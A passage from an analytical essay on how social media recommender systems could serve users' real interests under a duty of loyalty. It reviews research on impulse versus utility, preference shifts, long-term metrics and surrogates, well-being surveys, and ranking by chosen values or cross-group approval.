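I is the session's impulsive appeal and U is its utility. Their effects fade at rates a and b, respectively, and a must be larger than b so that the impulsive effect disappears sooner. The main simulations use a = 4 and b = 1.

Suppose an outrage session has I = 0.4 and U = 0.1, and a cooking session has I = 0.1 and U = 0.4. Straight afterwards, the outrage session adds 1.7 visits per day to the return rate and the cooking session adds 0.8. The two effects are equal after about eleven hours, and after a full day the cooking session adds 0.15 visits per day and the outrage session adds 0.07. Both kinds of session produce one extra visit in total for every two sessions, so a platform that only counted visits would see no difference between them.

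Agarwal and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, enough data on visits will separate the two effects. They tested this on synthetic data generated from the same model. Ranking by the inferred utility gave the simulated user the highest utility available, while ranking by a blend of both tastes gave only about half as much when the tastes conflicted even slightly.

The method needs a lot of data. One test used about a million sessions from a single simulated user. A person who opened an app ten times a day would take 280 years to produce that many. The researchers suggest pooling data from users who behave alike, and a platform could also accept rougher estimates. The proof also assumes that what a user sees does not depend on when they visited before, but commercial feeds respond to every visit.

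More seriously, the method fails when impulse and utility fade at the same speed. It also leaves out long-term addiction. Someone who has returned every day for years and wishes he could stop would look like a satisfied user, though he is the user who most needs a duty of loyalty. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge this omission, but reply that other research finds a positive correlation between utility and long-term retention, so the method should on average be a better guide than engagement. That is plausible, but a method that is better on average could still fail compulsive users.

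### What the user would otherwise be doing

A recommender could correctly identify a user's considered preferences and still fail him, because he might ignore its recommendations. One of the researchers who wrote *Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2024) once kept a DVD of *Lawrence of Arabia* for four months and returned it unwatched.

Their model gives each option an "enrichment" (its real value to the user) and a "temptation" (its immediate pull). The user picks the option with the highest weighted mix of the two, and the options include things outside the app. Suppose our user gives enrichment a weight of 0.25 and temptation 0.75:

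| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking lesson | 8 | 2 | 3.50 |
| Outrage clip | 3 | 9 | 7.50 |
| Going to bed | 6 | 3 | 3.75 |
| Online gambling | 0 | 8 | 6.00 |

If the user's alternative is going to sleep, the platform should recommend the cooking lesson. He will find it dull and go to sleep, which gives him an enrichment of 6, whereas watching the outrage clip would have given him 3. If his alternative is gambling, the platform should recommend the outrage clip, because he would leave the cooking lesson to gamble. Anwar and colleagues prove that when the platform knows these values, it does best to recommend the item with the highest expected enrichment, taking into account that the user may choose something else.

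The method estimates enrichment and temptation by combining choices with ratings, on the assumption that people are more reflective when they rate something than when they choose it. In a simulation with 1,000 users, the resulting recommender beat four alternatives, including ranking by enrichment alone. It also beat ranking by ratings and ranking by clicks in a test using real ratings from the film site MovieLens, though the clicks had to be simulated.

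Companies seem unlikely to voluntarily adopt a recommender that encourages people to log off and sleep. The method also fits awkwardly with a duty that grew out of privacy law, because the platform has to know how good the user's alternatives are. Anwar and colleagues suggest brief surveys about life outside the app, but a company could use the same answers to work out when its users are most vulnerable.

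A recommender can also suggest nothing. In *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, Uğurel and Yabe (2026) propose two conditions for suggesting an outing. Either the user must be likely enough to benefit after accounting for the cost of the trip, or the outing must be nearly as good as the best one available. The first resembles a no-conflict rule, and the second is closer to the user-maximizing rule. They test both conditions on simulated travellers.

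*Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives* (Livella, Bolis and colleagues, 2026) combines a module rewarded for engagement with one rewarded when users avoid long sessions, and tests them on simulated users with habitual and goal-directed selves. With an engagement-only recommender, most users for whom most content was addictive became addicted. Adding the second module reduced addiction, but many users eventually left altogether. Training the two modules on each other's feedback kept more users in a pattern of moderate use. If real users behaved the same way, a company would have less reason to fear such a design, but the simulation has only a few states and no social contact.

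### Why behaviour cannot settle the matter

Most of these tests used simulated users, whose true utility the researchers had set. On a real platform, nobody knows users' true utility, and more behavioural data may not reveal it.

In the two-selves model, the formula for session length is symmetric in p and q, so swapping their values leaves the distribution of session lengths unchanged. With v at 3 and W at 1, a user with q = 0.5 and p = 0.75 watches five items on average and gets a utility of 1, while a user with q = 0.75 and p = 0.5 also watches five on average but gets a utility of 7. A platform therefore cannot learn from session lengths alone which of these users it is serving, however many sessions it records.

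The difficulty is not limited to this model. Researchers who infer goals from behaviour look for a reward function, which gives every outcome a score, that would explain what the person did. Many reward functions fit the same behaviour, even if the person is perfectly rational. If our user picks the outrage clip over the cooking lesson, scores of 10 and 9 explain the choice as well as scores of 10 and 1.

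If the person may also be irrational, even the order of his preferences is uncertain. Suppose he watches outrage videos every night instead of sleeping. He may prefer the videos and be choosing well, or he may prefer sleep and reliably choose what he will regret. Both explanations fit the record perfectly, and they would still fit after more nights of the same behaviour. To decide between them, the observer has to assume something about the mistakes people make.

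Each method brings in such an assumption from outside the data. Milli, Belli and Hardt assume that pressing a particular button reflects what a user values, Agarwal and colleagues assume that impulses fade quickly, and Anwar and colleagues assume that ratings are more reliable than choices. All three assumptions are reasonable, but a company could pick the one that makes its feed look best. A court reviewing an inferred measure of users' interests should therefore ask first for the assumptions behind it, and for some check against what users say. A few thousand survey answers about whole sessions might be enough to distinguish the user who gets 1 from the user who gets 7.

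### Should a fiduciary be more patient than the user?

The observer must also assume a discount rate. In the earlier example, a user with a discount factor of 0.8 would watch an hour of outrage worth 5 tonight, even though the lost sleep costs him 6 tomorrow. A perfectly patient user who loses only 4 by staying up would watch it too. They behave identically, although by a patient person's standard the hour harms the first user and benefits the second.

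Benthall and Shekman would allow a fiduciary extra patience. Whether that patience is respectful or paternalistic depends on the distinction economists draw between impatience and inconsistency. The impatient user above has consistent preferences. If we asked him the day before, he would discount both the pleasure and the lost sleep by one more day and still plan to watch.

An inconsistent user might discount anything after the current day to 70% of its value, however far off it is. Watching tonight brings him pleasure worth 5 and later harm worth 6. The day before, both are in the future, so watching is worth 0.7 × (5 − 6) = −0.7 and he plans to go to bed. Tonight, only the harm is discounted, so watching is worth 5 − 0.7 × 6 = 0.8 and he breaks his plan.

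A fiduciary who holds the inconsistent user to his plan is applying a judgement he made himself at a calmer moment, whereas imposing the same restraint on the impatient user replaces that user's values with the fiduciary's. So a fiduciary should probably give the future as much weight as the user's own plans do, and only rarely more. The exceptions would include children and people who do not realize how much the lost sleep will harm them.

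The time limits and break reminders that users set for themselves are some evidence of their plans. Kleinberg and colleagues note that if more users choose break reminders as engagement rises, the platform can infer that the extra engagement is lowering their utility. But few people change their settings, so the absence of a limit or reminder proves little.

Plans can also be too strict. Kleinberg and colleagues assume, rather than show, that the deliberate self's preferences are the user's real ones. In Khambatta's experiment, people got less enjoyment from the articles they would ideally read than from the ones they would actually choose. Someone who resolves every January to watch only lectures may be expressing guilt, and a friend who knew him well would not hold him to the resolution.

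### Feeds that change what users want

The two-selves model and the System-2 recommender both treat the user's tastes as fixed. But a feed can change those tastes, and when it does, it is judged by preferences it helped shape.

Suppose our user finds 80% of cooking lessons worthwhile and expects to go on doing so. He finds only 30% of outrage clips worthwhile, but after watching them for a month he would acquire the taste and find 85% worthwhile. Over a year, he would find 80% of a cooking feed worthwhile and about 80.4% of an outrage feed. A recommender built to maximize his satisfaction over the year would therefore show him outrage clips and change his taste. This would happen even if it interpreted every click correctly, and his survey answers would confirm that it had met its objective.

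In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) train a model on past interactions to predict how a new recommender would change its users' preferences, so that designers can examine the change before release. They penalize recommenders that would move preferences outside a range considered safe, which can be based on how preferences would have changed without the system's influence. In simulations, this avoided manipulative recommendations while still producing engagement. But the safe range is another baseline that somebody has to choose, and a user who has spent ten years on a feed has no obvious uninfluenced preferences to compare with.

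Users may also click less to limit a platform's influence on their opinions. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) simulates users who can respond this way. Those who cut back adaptively usually ended up better off, while the platform did best when users' clicking habits never changed. If real users do this, fewer clicks may reflect caution, and a system that treats them as a lack of interest will misjudge what people want.

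This leaves the question of which self the company owes loyalty to. If it sided with the earlier self, it would have to condemn every acquired taste, including a love of jazz that began with a good recommendation, but if it sided with the later self, it could justify any feed that had changed users into people who liked it. Asking both selves helps in many cases. The jazz listener would probably have welcomed the change beforehand and is glad of it now, whereas our user would have been dismayed to learn that he would come to enjoy outrage.

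When the two selves disagree, the no-conflict rule offers a partial answer. Applying it requires knowing whether the company profits from the change in the user's preferences and whether the user would have objected to that change in advance, but not which self is right. A platform could find out by recording what new users say they want, assigning some of them to a feed without the suspect feature, and asking both groups again six months later. If the users with the feature have moved away from what they first said they wanted and towards content that earns the company more, their present satisfaction should not count for much in the company's defence.

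## Long-term satisfaction, retention and well-being as targets

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports that most online experiments last two weeks or less, although companies care most about results that take a quarter or a year to appear. The paper came out of a workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. The same delay complicates a duty of loyalty. A user may enjoy a clip tonight and sleep badly for a month, but the platform has to score the clip before he sees it. To rank by long-term outcomes, the platform needs a measure that predicts them and is available when it ranks the clip.

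### When the short run misleads

YouTube once demoted videos it considered trashy or tabloid-like. Three weeks later, people were watching 0.5% less. By three months, watch time had recovered and exceeded that of a holdout group. Facebook ran a similar experiment in reverse, giving a random group of users a feed ranked with fewer quality terms. The terms that mattered most were those against clickbait and "ad farms", sites that exist mainly to show ads. After a month, these users were more active by most measures, with about 0.4% more impressions, but after two years they were less active than other users. A two-week launch test would have led YouTube to reject its change and Facebook to scrap its quality terms.

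Sigerson and colleagues collected other examples. When Facebook stopped sending notifications of little relevance, time spent fell at first but was higher after a year. When Bing deliberately made some users' search results worse, those users searched more to finish the same task, then gradually came back less often.

Such reversals seem to be uncommon. Microsoft could not find an experiment in which a significant result later became significant in the opposite direction, and in 95% of 200 Netflix tests, the launch decision after two weeks would have matched the one after two months. But two months may be too short, because YouTube reported its recovery at three months and Facebook its reversal at two years. Participants at the workshop also named changes to content quality as one of the few areas where reversals are more common. Many changes that a loyalty duty might require, such as demoting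 our outrage clip, affect content quality.

Even when an effect doesn't reverse, a short test can miss most of it. On social media, a ranking change takes about a month to produce half of its eventual effect on daily users. If the gap between the current and eventual effect shrinks by the same percentage each day, a one-week test captures about 15% of the eventual effect and a two-week test about 28%.

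In Hendrix (2024), *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement*, Ravi Iyer, who worked at Meta for four and a half years, said teams favour short-term metrics because it is hard to convince people that something bad for their current metrics will be good in two years. A company that drops its clickbait filter after a promising two-week trial without it harms its own business as well as its users, which looks more like a failure of care than of loyalty.

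Long holdouts would catch such mistakes, and the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* recommends that platforms run them continuously. But engineers keep changing the feed during the experiment, so the result often measures the combined effect of a series of changes. Companies also stop obviously harmful experiments early, which is good for users but leaves little evidence about how harm develops.

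### Predicting the outcome early

A company that cannot wait for a long-term outcome can try to predict it from an early measurement, called a surrogate. Medical researchers do this when they judge a drug by its effect on blood pressure before they know whether it prevents heart attacks. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines several early measurements into one prediction of the long-term outcome.

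Suppose our platform wants to know how a new feature will affect the number of days on which people open the app in month six. Using records of past users, it fits a model that predicts this number from one week of behaviour:

predicted days in month six = 4 + 2 × (active days in the week) + 5 × (share of clips finished)

The platform then gives the feature to a random group for a week. If the feature raises active days by 0.10 and lowers the share of clips finished by 0.02, the predicted effect is 2 × 0.10 − 5 × 0.02 = +0.10 days, so the platform would launch it.

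*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists the assumptions behind this method. Users who get the feature must not differ in hidden ways from those who don't, which random assignment ensures. The feature must affect the month-six outcome only through the early measurements in the model. Those measurements must also predict the later outcome in the new experiment as they did in the old records.

The last two are hard to satisfy. People with a lot of free time tend to be active both this week and in month six, so the model overestimates how much this week's activity affects later activity. Suppose an extra active day actually adds 0.5 days in month six, and free time explains the rest of the correlation. The true effect of the feature is 0.5 × 0.10 − 5 × 0.02 = −0.05 days, so the platform has launched a feature that reduces activity in month six. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox.

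The method's record is mixed. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), a study of discounts for newspaper subscribers, found that after the first month the index gave much the same estimates as actual revenue over 18 months. Targeting by short-term revenue alone did not do detectably better than the newspaper's existing policy. But when researchers compared such predictions with a 21-month advertising experiment at Pandora, an internet radio service, methods based on ordinary usage data were often biased and sometimes got the direction of the effect wrong. Workshop participants told Sigerson and colleagues that an elaborate index often does little better than the short-run version of the outcome.

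Teams can also game a surrogate. One participant imagined a team that learns day-7 engagement predicts day-60 engagement, and so starts sending a notification every seven days. Day-7 engagement would rise but would no longer predict much about day 60.

These examples all predict revenue or continued use. A company could equally predict answers to a well-being survey six months later, but it would need long experiments in which well-being changed, and almost none exist.

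### Ranking by expected return

A surrogate index evaluates a feature, but a ranker must score each item. Return visits are a difficult target because they are rare compared with clicks and depend only slightly on any one recommendation. In *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems*, Wang, Sharma and colleagues (2022) looked for session behaviour that predicts whether users revisit a Google platform. They chose five signals: variety, repeated consumption, high-quality consumption, persistent interest in a topic, and returns to particular pages. In live experiments, training the recommender on these signals improved long-term results.

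Spotify's podcast recommender has a particularly simple formula, which Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2023) describe in *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term*:

score = p(first listen) × (1 + expected number of days the user returns to the show)

The first part is the prediction Spotify already used. The second comes from a model trained on people who discovered each show more than 60 days earlier, and it estimates how often a listener with similar tastes would come back. Maystre and colleagues track returns to a single show because the effect of one recommendation on a person's overall use is too small to measure. They compare measuring that effect to working out how one unhealthy meal affects lifetime health.

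Spotify showed each user in the test one recommendation on the home screen and tracked their listening for 60 days. For 37% of users, all versions of the recommender chose the same show. Among the rest, the long-term version raised minutes spent on the recommended show by 81% and the number of days users listened to it by 32%, compared with recommending the show the user was most likely to try. However, fewer users tried the recommended show. In a larger experiment, the long-term approach also improved results across the whole app.

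Spotify can sometimes learn about a new show in less than 60 days. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) describes a system that revises its estimate of the 60-day result as listening data arrives, because that result becomes more predictable over time.

To apply the same formula to our three clips, we count the days on which the user returns to the same creator. Suppose he would return on 2 days after the outrage clip, 4 after the cooking lesson and 3 after the friend's news. The scores are 0.60 × 3 = 1.8, 0.50 × 5 = 2.5 and 0.40 × 4 = 1.6, so the cooking lesson ranks first. But if he would return on 8 days after the outrage clip, its score is 0.60 × 9 = 5.4 and it ranks first again.

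Maystre and colleagues say they want to help people form satisfying listening habits, but their model learns only how often people come back. That may be good enough for podcasts, since a listener who returns to a half-hour show eight times probably likes it. Treating return as a sign of satisfaction is riskier for short clips that play automatically. Asking users whether they will return, as Meta did with Retentive Relevance, does not solve this problem, because people can correctly predict that they will continue a habit they regret.

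### Asking about the whole experience

Platforms can also ask people about their overall experience, satisfaction or well-being. These surveys capture effects that a question about one clip would miss, such as a session that went on too long. But if a user says on Sunday that he had a bad week, the platform cannot tell which of several hundred clips contributed to it, so his answer is of little use as a training label. Cunningham and colleagues report that two platforms at the 2024 workshop instead used satisfaction surveys to judge new features or progress against a holdout.

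Most ranking changes were too small for these surveys to detect reliably. An internal Facebook document described measures of users' sentiment as "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions". In 2018 the company moved towards ranking by "meaningful social interactions", which favoured posts likely to get people talking to each other. This was one of its largest changes, yet in a holdout test it raised the number of users reporting the highest level of satisfaction by only 0.5%.

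Narrower questions work better. Meta regularly asked users whether they had seen or experienced bullying, nudity, misinformation and other problems in the past seven days. In 2020 Instagram used such answers to establish that recent changes had made bullying less severe but no less common. One platform said it could reduce unwanted contact between strangers and teenagers but found it very hard to raise general well-being. Another suggested asking users about their last session, as a compromise between asking about one item and about their life as a whole.

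A survey of current users also leaves out people who have quit. Suppose 800 users rate their satisfaction at 7 out of 10 and 200 rate it at 2, for an average of 6.0. If a new feature drives away 100 of the unhappy users, the average among the remaining users rises to 6.4. A platform that follows only its survey would count this as a success, so it also needs to track departures.

### How many people it takes to see a small effect

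Ranking changes usually move broad measures such as well-being and polarization by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. A change of 0.05 would move someone from the 50th percentile of the population to about the 52nd. Facebook surveyed 100,000 people in 2018 to compare its "meaningful social interactions" ranking with a six-month holdout, and found no difference in general well-being. When Instagram hid like counts, reports of negative social comparison fell by 2%, but general well-being did not change.

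The size of the sample determines what such a survey can find. For two equal groups, a common standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% risk of a false alarm. The number of people needed in each group is then:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

Here d is the difference in standard deviations. Halving it quadruples the number of people.

| Difference to detect | Answers per group | Answers in total |
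|---|---|---|
| 0.05 SD | about 6,300 | about 12,600 |
| 0.02 SD | about 39,000 | about 78,000 |
| 0.01 SD | about 157,000 | about 314,000 |

If Facebook had split its 100,000 people evenly between the holdout and the comparison group, the survey could have reliably detected a difference of about 0.018. If only one in ten had been in the holdout, the smallest difference it could have reliably detected would have been about 0.03. So the survey is good evidence against an average effect of 0.05, but it could easily have missed an effect of 0.01.

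These figures are for people who answer the survey. If only 2% reply, a company needs to ask nearly 16 million people to detect 0.01. Surveying the same people before and after the change cuts the number needed by about half if their two answers correlate at 0.7. Only the largest platforms can run surveys on this scale, so smaller companies could not comply with a law that required everyone to detect 0.01.

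### Five altered feeds and one well-being score

The largest recent test outside the companies' control ran for six months around the 2024 US election. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to change what people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X. They randomly assigned 9,386 users to keep their normal feeds or receive one of five alternatives, which promoted constructive posts, replaced some political posts or added reliable news. Participants rated how often they had felt cheerful, calm, active, rested and interested in their daily lives over the previous two weeks.

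| Outcome, all five feeds combined | Change | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Well-being | −0.003 SD | 0.019 |
| Reported experience on the platforms | −0.038 SD | 0.012 |
| Hostility between supporters of the two parties | −0.027 SD | 0.012 |

The well-being result is close to zero, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.040 to +0.034. A large average effect is therefore unlikely, but one as big as the changes in the other two rows is still possible. None of the five feeds had a significant effect on well-being by itself.

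The experience score combined questions about whether people had made a meaningful connection, learned something useful, had a negative experience or seen content that was bad for the world. It fell mainly because of the feed that added news and the one that challenged political stereotypes. A company that measured only well-being would have missed this drop. Time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit but rose by 0.32 on X, so it was not a good indicator of users' experience either.

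The researchers designed four of the feeds to reduce polarization and the fifth to increase knowledge of the news, so the result does not show that a feed built to improve well-being would fail. The extension worked only on desktop computers, but most people use social media mainly on their phones. Only 3,739 people completed the final survey.

### What a null result leaves open

A platform can fairly argue that repeated null results limit how much harm an ordinary ranking change does to the average user, but they don't show that the feed itself is harmless. Both groups in these experiments still had a feed, usually one that ranked posts by much the same signals, so the experiments couldn't measure the effects of what the feeds had in common. The trial in which people left Facebook for four weeks compared leaving the platform with continuing to use it, and found that the well-being of those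 who left improved.

Averages can also hide serious harm to a minority. Suppose a change lowers well-being by half a standard deviation for 5% of users and doesn't affect anyone else. The average falls by only 0.025 standard deviations, and an experiment would need about 25,000 people per group to detect that. If the company could identify the vulnerable users in advance, it would need only about 63 of them per group. Diet videos, for example, may be harmless to most viewers but dangerous to someone with an eating disorder. YouTube has changed its recommender to reduce "unhealthy" viewing among the 5% of users who saw the most of it.

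Platforms disagree about how common such differences are. Several told Cunningham and colleagues that they frequently saw large differences by country, age or how often people used the product, while others thought that most ranking changes affected most groups in roughly the same proportion. Stray and colleagues found no significant differences in the effect on well-being by party, race or gender, but those categories are weak indicators of who is vulnerable to a feed.

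Experiments on viewers also miss effects on the people who write posts. If Facebook rewards outrage, publishers may write more of it, and users in both the treatment and control groups will see it. Comparing the groups would then show no difference, even if everyone's feed had become worse. Many publishers say that ranking changes affect them in ways these experiments do not capture, and Iyer recalls some telling Meta that its incentives led them to publish things they were not proud of. To measure such effects, a company would have to change the ranking for a whole country or language and compare it with others, which is slower and less precise than assigning individual users at random.

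The burden of proof also affects a company's incentive to run large surveys. If a plaintiff has to show a statistically significant drop in well-being, the company benefits from running surveys too small to detect one. If the company has to show that any drop is smaller than some limit, small surveys make its case harder to prove. The altered feeds in Stray's experiment would meet a limit of 0.05 standard deviations, because the lower end of the confidence interval is −0.040, but not a limit of 0.02.

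### Do people return to what benefits them?

Well-being is hard to measure, so retention is a tempting substitute. Stray argued to Hendrix that someone who returns to a product over months or years is probably getting something out of it, and that people do spend more of their time on things that matter to them. The long holdout experiments partly support this. Although clickbait and tabloid material had increased short-term activity, Facebook users shown more clickbait eventually drifted away, and YouTube viewers shown less tabloid material came back.

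*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) provides the best evidence against equating users' return to a platform with benefit. In a randomized experiment, participants who were temporarily paid to use social media less continued to use it less after the payments ended, which suggests that social media use is habit-forming. Other participants could set limits on their future screen time, and they cut their use substantially. People with no self-control problem would have had little reason to restrict themselves.

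Allcott and colleagues fitted an economic model to these results and estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. They also found that people paid too little attention to how habits form and were only partly aware of their self-control problems. According to *Hooked on your smartphone?*, a summary from Stanford's SIEPR, participants with limits or payments were less likely to report losing sleep or using their phones to procrastinate.

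The 31% is an average across people and apps, and it depends on the model. It doesn't show which clips filled the unwanted minutes or how much ranking contributes to the problem. It also implies that the other 69% of use would remain if people had no self-control problems, so it doesn't support the idea that people get nothing from social media. In their 2026 policy brief, *Digital addiction*, the same researchers recommend that policymakers consider helping people act on their own long-run preferences.

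Retention has one advantage over time spent. If our user cuts his daily use from 60 minutes to 41, he still counts as a daily user, so a company that targets only daily users loses nothing by helping him stop sooner. But if cutting back weakens his habit, as the experiment suggests, he may later skip days, which would give the company a reason to keep him scrolling. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about chatbots, where retention targets reward continued use even when a person would be better off with less.

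A platform could test how well retention tracks benefit for its own users. It could offer a random group an easy way to limit their daily use at sign-up, then compare their sleep, regret and satisfaction with those of other users three months later. If the group offered the limit used the app less and reported being better off, the company would have little basis for treating the lost minutes as a loss to users. The follow-up should include people who have left the app by then.

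Even someone with perfect self-control may return to a feed that makes him worse off. Suppose a user and his friends each get a value of 0 if none of them use the app and −2 if they all do. Anyone who leaves alone misses the invitations and the jokes, and gets −5. They all stay, so retention is perfect even though the app makes each of them worse off.

Economists call this a collective trap. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn et al., 2023) reports an experiment with American college students who used TikTok and Instagram. On average, the students wanted to be paid to give up their accounts if other students kept theirs, but they were willing to pay for everyone to leave together. A company would normally cite the amount students wanted for leaving alone as the value of its service.

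The app passes a loyalty rule when the baseline is how our user would fare if only he left, because −2 is better than −5, but it fails when the baseline is a world in which his friends leave too, because −2 is worse than 0. Reordering clips cannot fully remove the trap, but it can make staying less harmful. A feed that put the friend's news first and then let him stop would give him most of what he came for in a few minutes.

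## Ranking by named values and by the interests of users as a group

Clicks, survey answers and return visits measure users individually, so they tend to miss harms that users suffer as a group. A platform can instead pick a value, such as less hostility between supporters of rival parties, and score every post for it. This used to be impractical because people would have had to label millions of posts by hand, but large language models can now apply a written definition to a batch of posts in seconds.

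### From a questionnaire to a ranking score

In *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions*, Jia, Lam and colleagues (2023) call a score built this way a societal objective function. They started from a scale that political scientists had used in a study of more than 32,000 people. The scale covers eight "anti-democratic attitudes", including dislike of the other party's supporters, support for partisan violence and opposition to bipartisan cooperation.

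The scale describes people, so the researchers had to adapt it to posts. They wrote rules for rating, from 1 to 3, how strongly a post would promote each attitude in its readers. For partisan animosity, raters check for partisan name-calling and for emotion or exaggeration. A post with neither gets 1, one gets 2, and both gets 3. The eight ratings add up to between 8 and 24. Two researchers rated 405 political Facebook posts this way and agreed closely.

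They then gave the same rules to GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, as written instructions. On 200 posts held back for testing, the model's totals had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the human totals, where 1 would mean the same order. It did badly on two of the eight attitudes, which few posts expressed. The last step is to sort the feed so that the posts with the highest totals go to the bottom.

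In the first experiment, which used the human ratings, 1,380 American Democrats and Republicans read 60 political posts in one of six versions of a feed, or saw no feed. They then rated their feelings towards the other party on a thermometer from 0 to 100.

| Feed | Hostility compared with the engagement-ranked feed |
|---|---|
| High-scoring posts moved to the bottom | −4.97 |
| High-scoring posts replaced | −4.48 |
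| High-scoring posts hidden behind a warning | −3.21 (not significant) |
| Equal balance of left and right | −0.95 (not significant) |
| Chronological order | −4.82 |
| No feed | −8.07 |

A second experiment, with 558 people, used GPT-4's ratings and lowered hostility by 5.5 points. Time spent on the feed did not differ significantly in either experiment. The effect came mainly from people with weak party loyalties, and the first experiment found no change in support for undemocratic practices.

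The method works, but chronological order did just as well without a language model, so much of the benefit may come from no longer ranking the most-liked political posts first. The test feed was also entirely political, but Jia and colleagues cite an estimate that politics makes up about 2% of posts on Facebook.

### Tests on people's own feeds

The same approach has since worked on a commercial feed. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a browser extension to re-rank the X feeds of 1,256 Democrats and Republicans during the 2024 election campaign. *Science* published the study in 2025. A language model flagged any political post that expressed at least four of the eight attitudes, about a tenth of everything participants saw. The feeds were left unchanged for three days. For the next week, the extension moved flagged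 posts down for some participants and added more of them for others.

Participants who saw fewer flagged posts ended up 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.15 to 4.06. Those who saw more became 2.48 degrees colder. In short surveys inside the feed, participants also reported about 5 points less anger and 4 points less sadness, out of 100, when flagged posts moved down. These emotional effects no longer appeared in the survey at the end of the study. Likes, reposts and time spent fell, but not significantly, and the study could have missed a small loss.

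The six-month trial by Stray and colleagues gives some evidence on whether such effects last. Hostility fell slightly on average across all five altered feeds, and two of the feeds had significant effects individually. One promoted constructive posts and demoted insults and outrage, which lowered hostility by 0.042 standard deviations. The other added news from 95 credible sources across the political spectrum and lowered it by 0.044. Promoting constructive posts without demoting toxic ones had no significant effect.

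The average result is only a little more than twice its standard error, and the researchers had registered ten primary outcomes, so it would be weak evidence by itself, but it is more convincing alongside Piccardi's. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other narrowed by 1.5 degrees, partly because they felt cooler towards their own side. It is debatable whether that counts as a benefit to them.

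Of the two successful feeds, the one that added news worsened users' reported experience of the platforms by 0.068 standard deviations and did not significantly improve their knowledge of the news. The one that demoted insults and outrage did not significantly worsen users' reported experience. A company that wanted to reduce hostility could therefore choose a method that did not detectably make its users worse off.

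### Letting users pick the values

In those experiments, researchers chose the value. *Alexandria* (Kolluri, Su and colleagues, 2025) let users choose from a library of 78 values, from "Wisdom" to "Adding humor". The researchers started with 145 values from six published lists, including Maslow's hierarchy of needs and a set of community values from Reddit. They then removed values that a language model could not judge from a single post and merged those that overlapped.

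A browser extension applies the user's choices to X. A language model rates how strongly each post expresses each chosen value (0, 1 or 2), and the user gives the value a weight between −1 and 1:

score = Σ weightᵥ × ratingᵥ

Suppose our user gives knowledge a weight of 0.5, friendship 0.4 and hostility −1. If each of our three clips strongly expresses a different one of these, the cooking lesson scores 1.0, the friend's news 0.8 and the outrage clip −2.0. These scores rank the clips in the user's own order. But the extension can only reorder posts that X has already selected, so it can't add cooking to a feed that has none.

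When tested against human raters, the model correctly judged 81% of the time whether a post expressed a value. Kolluri and colleagues then gave 257 people either the whole library or one of the six lists. People's choices varied widely, and most values were used by fewer than half of those who had the whole library. Their choices also depended on which values they were offered. People who had a short list containing "Equality" gave it an average weight of 0.50, while those with the whole library gave it 0.07, perhaps because they found more specific values such as "Tolerance". A company that decides which values to offer therefore has some control over what its users appear to value.

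Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, ranked feeds using 19 values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose theory describes which values tend to conflict, such as tradition and independent thought. They asked 250 people to set sliders for these values and then tell the resulting feed from X's own, with neither feed labelled. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. People who had moved one slider chose correctly 72.6% of the time, and those who had moved several did so 61.5% of the time.

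So users with complicated wishes could barely tell whether the system had followed them. This matters for enforcement because a user who cannot recognize his own settings is unlikely to notice when a company ignores them. Being able to recognize a feed is also weak evidence that it does the user any good.

### Rewarding approval from both sides

Bridging-based ranking promotes posts that appeal to people who usually disagree. Ovadya and Thorburn (2023), in *Bridging Systems*, present it as a goal for anything that allocates attention, including feeds and public deliberations. According to *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025), a study of Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, designers most often implement it as "diverse approval". One version, max-min agreement, scores an item by its approval in whichever group likes it least:

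bridging score = lowest approval rate in any group

The table applies this to four posts and two equally large groups of users.

| Post | Approval on the left | Approval on the right | Average | Bridging score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outrage clip | 90% | 20% | 55% | 20% |
| Accurate report on a party's corruption | 80% | 28% | 54% | 28% |
| Cooking lesson | 55% | 50% | 52.5% | 50% |
| False health tip | 52% | 51% | 51.5% | 51% |

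Ranking by average approval puts the outrage clip first. Bridging reverses the order and puts the false health tip first, because no one has a political reason to dislike it. It demotes the outrage clip, but also the accurate report, which one side would rather not read. Bridging measures agreement, so a platform that also wants accuracy needs a separate term for it.

The best-known use of bridging is Community Notes on X, where volunteers write notes that add context to posts. X shows a note publicly only if people on both sides of the political spectrum rate it helpful. Raters judge whether a note is helpful, which is a closer measure of quality than a like.

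There is little evidence that bridging improves the quality of whole feeds. One of the feeds in Stray's trial replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both average Democrats and average Republicans would find valuable and interesting. By itself, this feed had no significant effect on hostility, and it was the only one of the five feeds that reduced time spent on X. It also relied on predictions of approval, so the trial did not test how a feed based on actual votes would do.

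### Whose interests a named value serves

Ranking by values that a user chose fits a duty to that user under either model of loyalty. The choice is an instruction, and it probably reflects the user's considered view better than clicks do. As with other user controls, someone still has to set the values for users who never open the settings menu.

Ranking by a value chosen for society's benefit is harder to justify as loyalty to the user. A user may enjoy an outrage clip and be no worse off, even if he then insults other people and hurts them. A lawyer who softened a client's case to preserve public harmony would be disloyal to the client, even if the motive was admirable.

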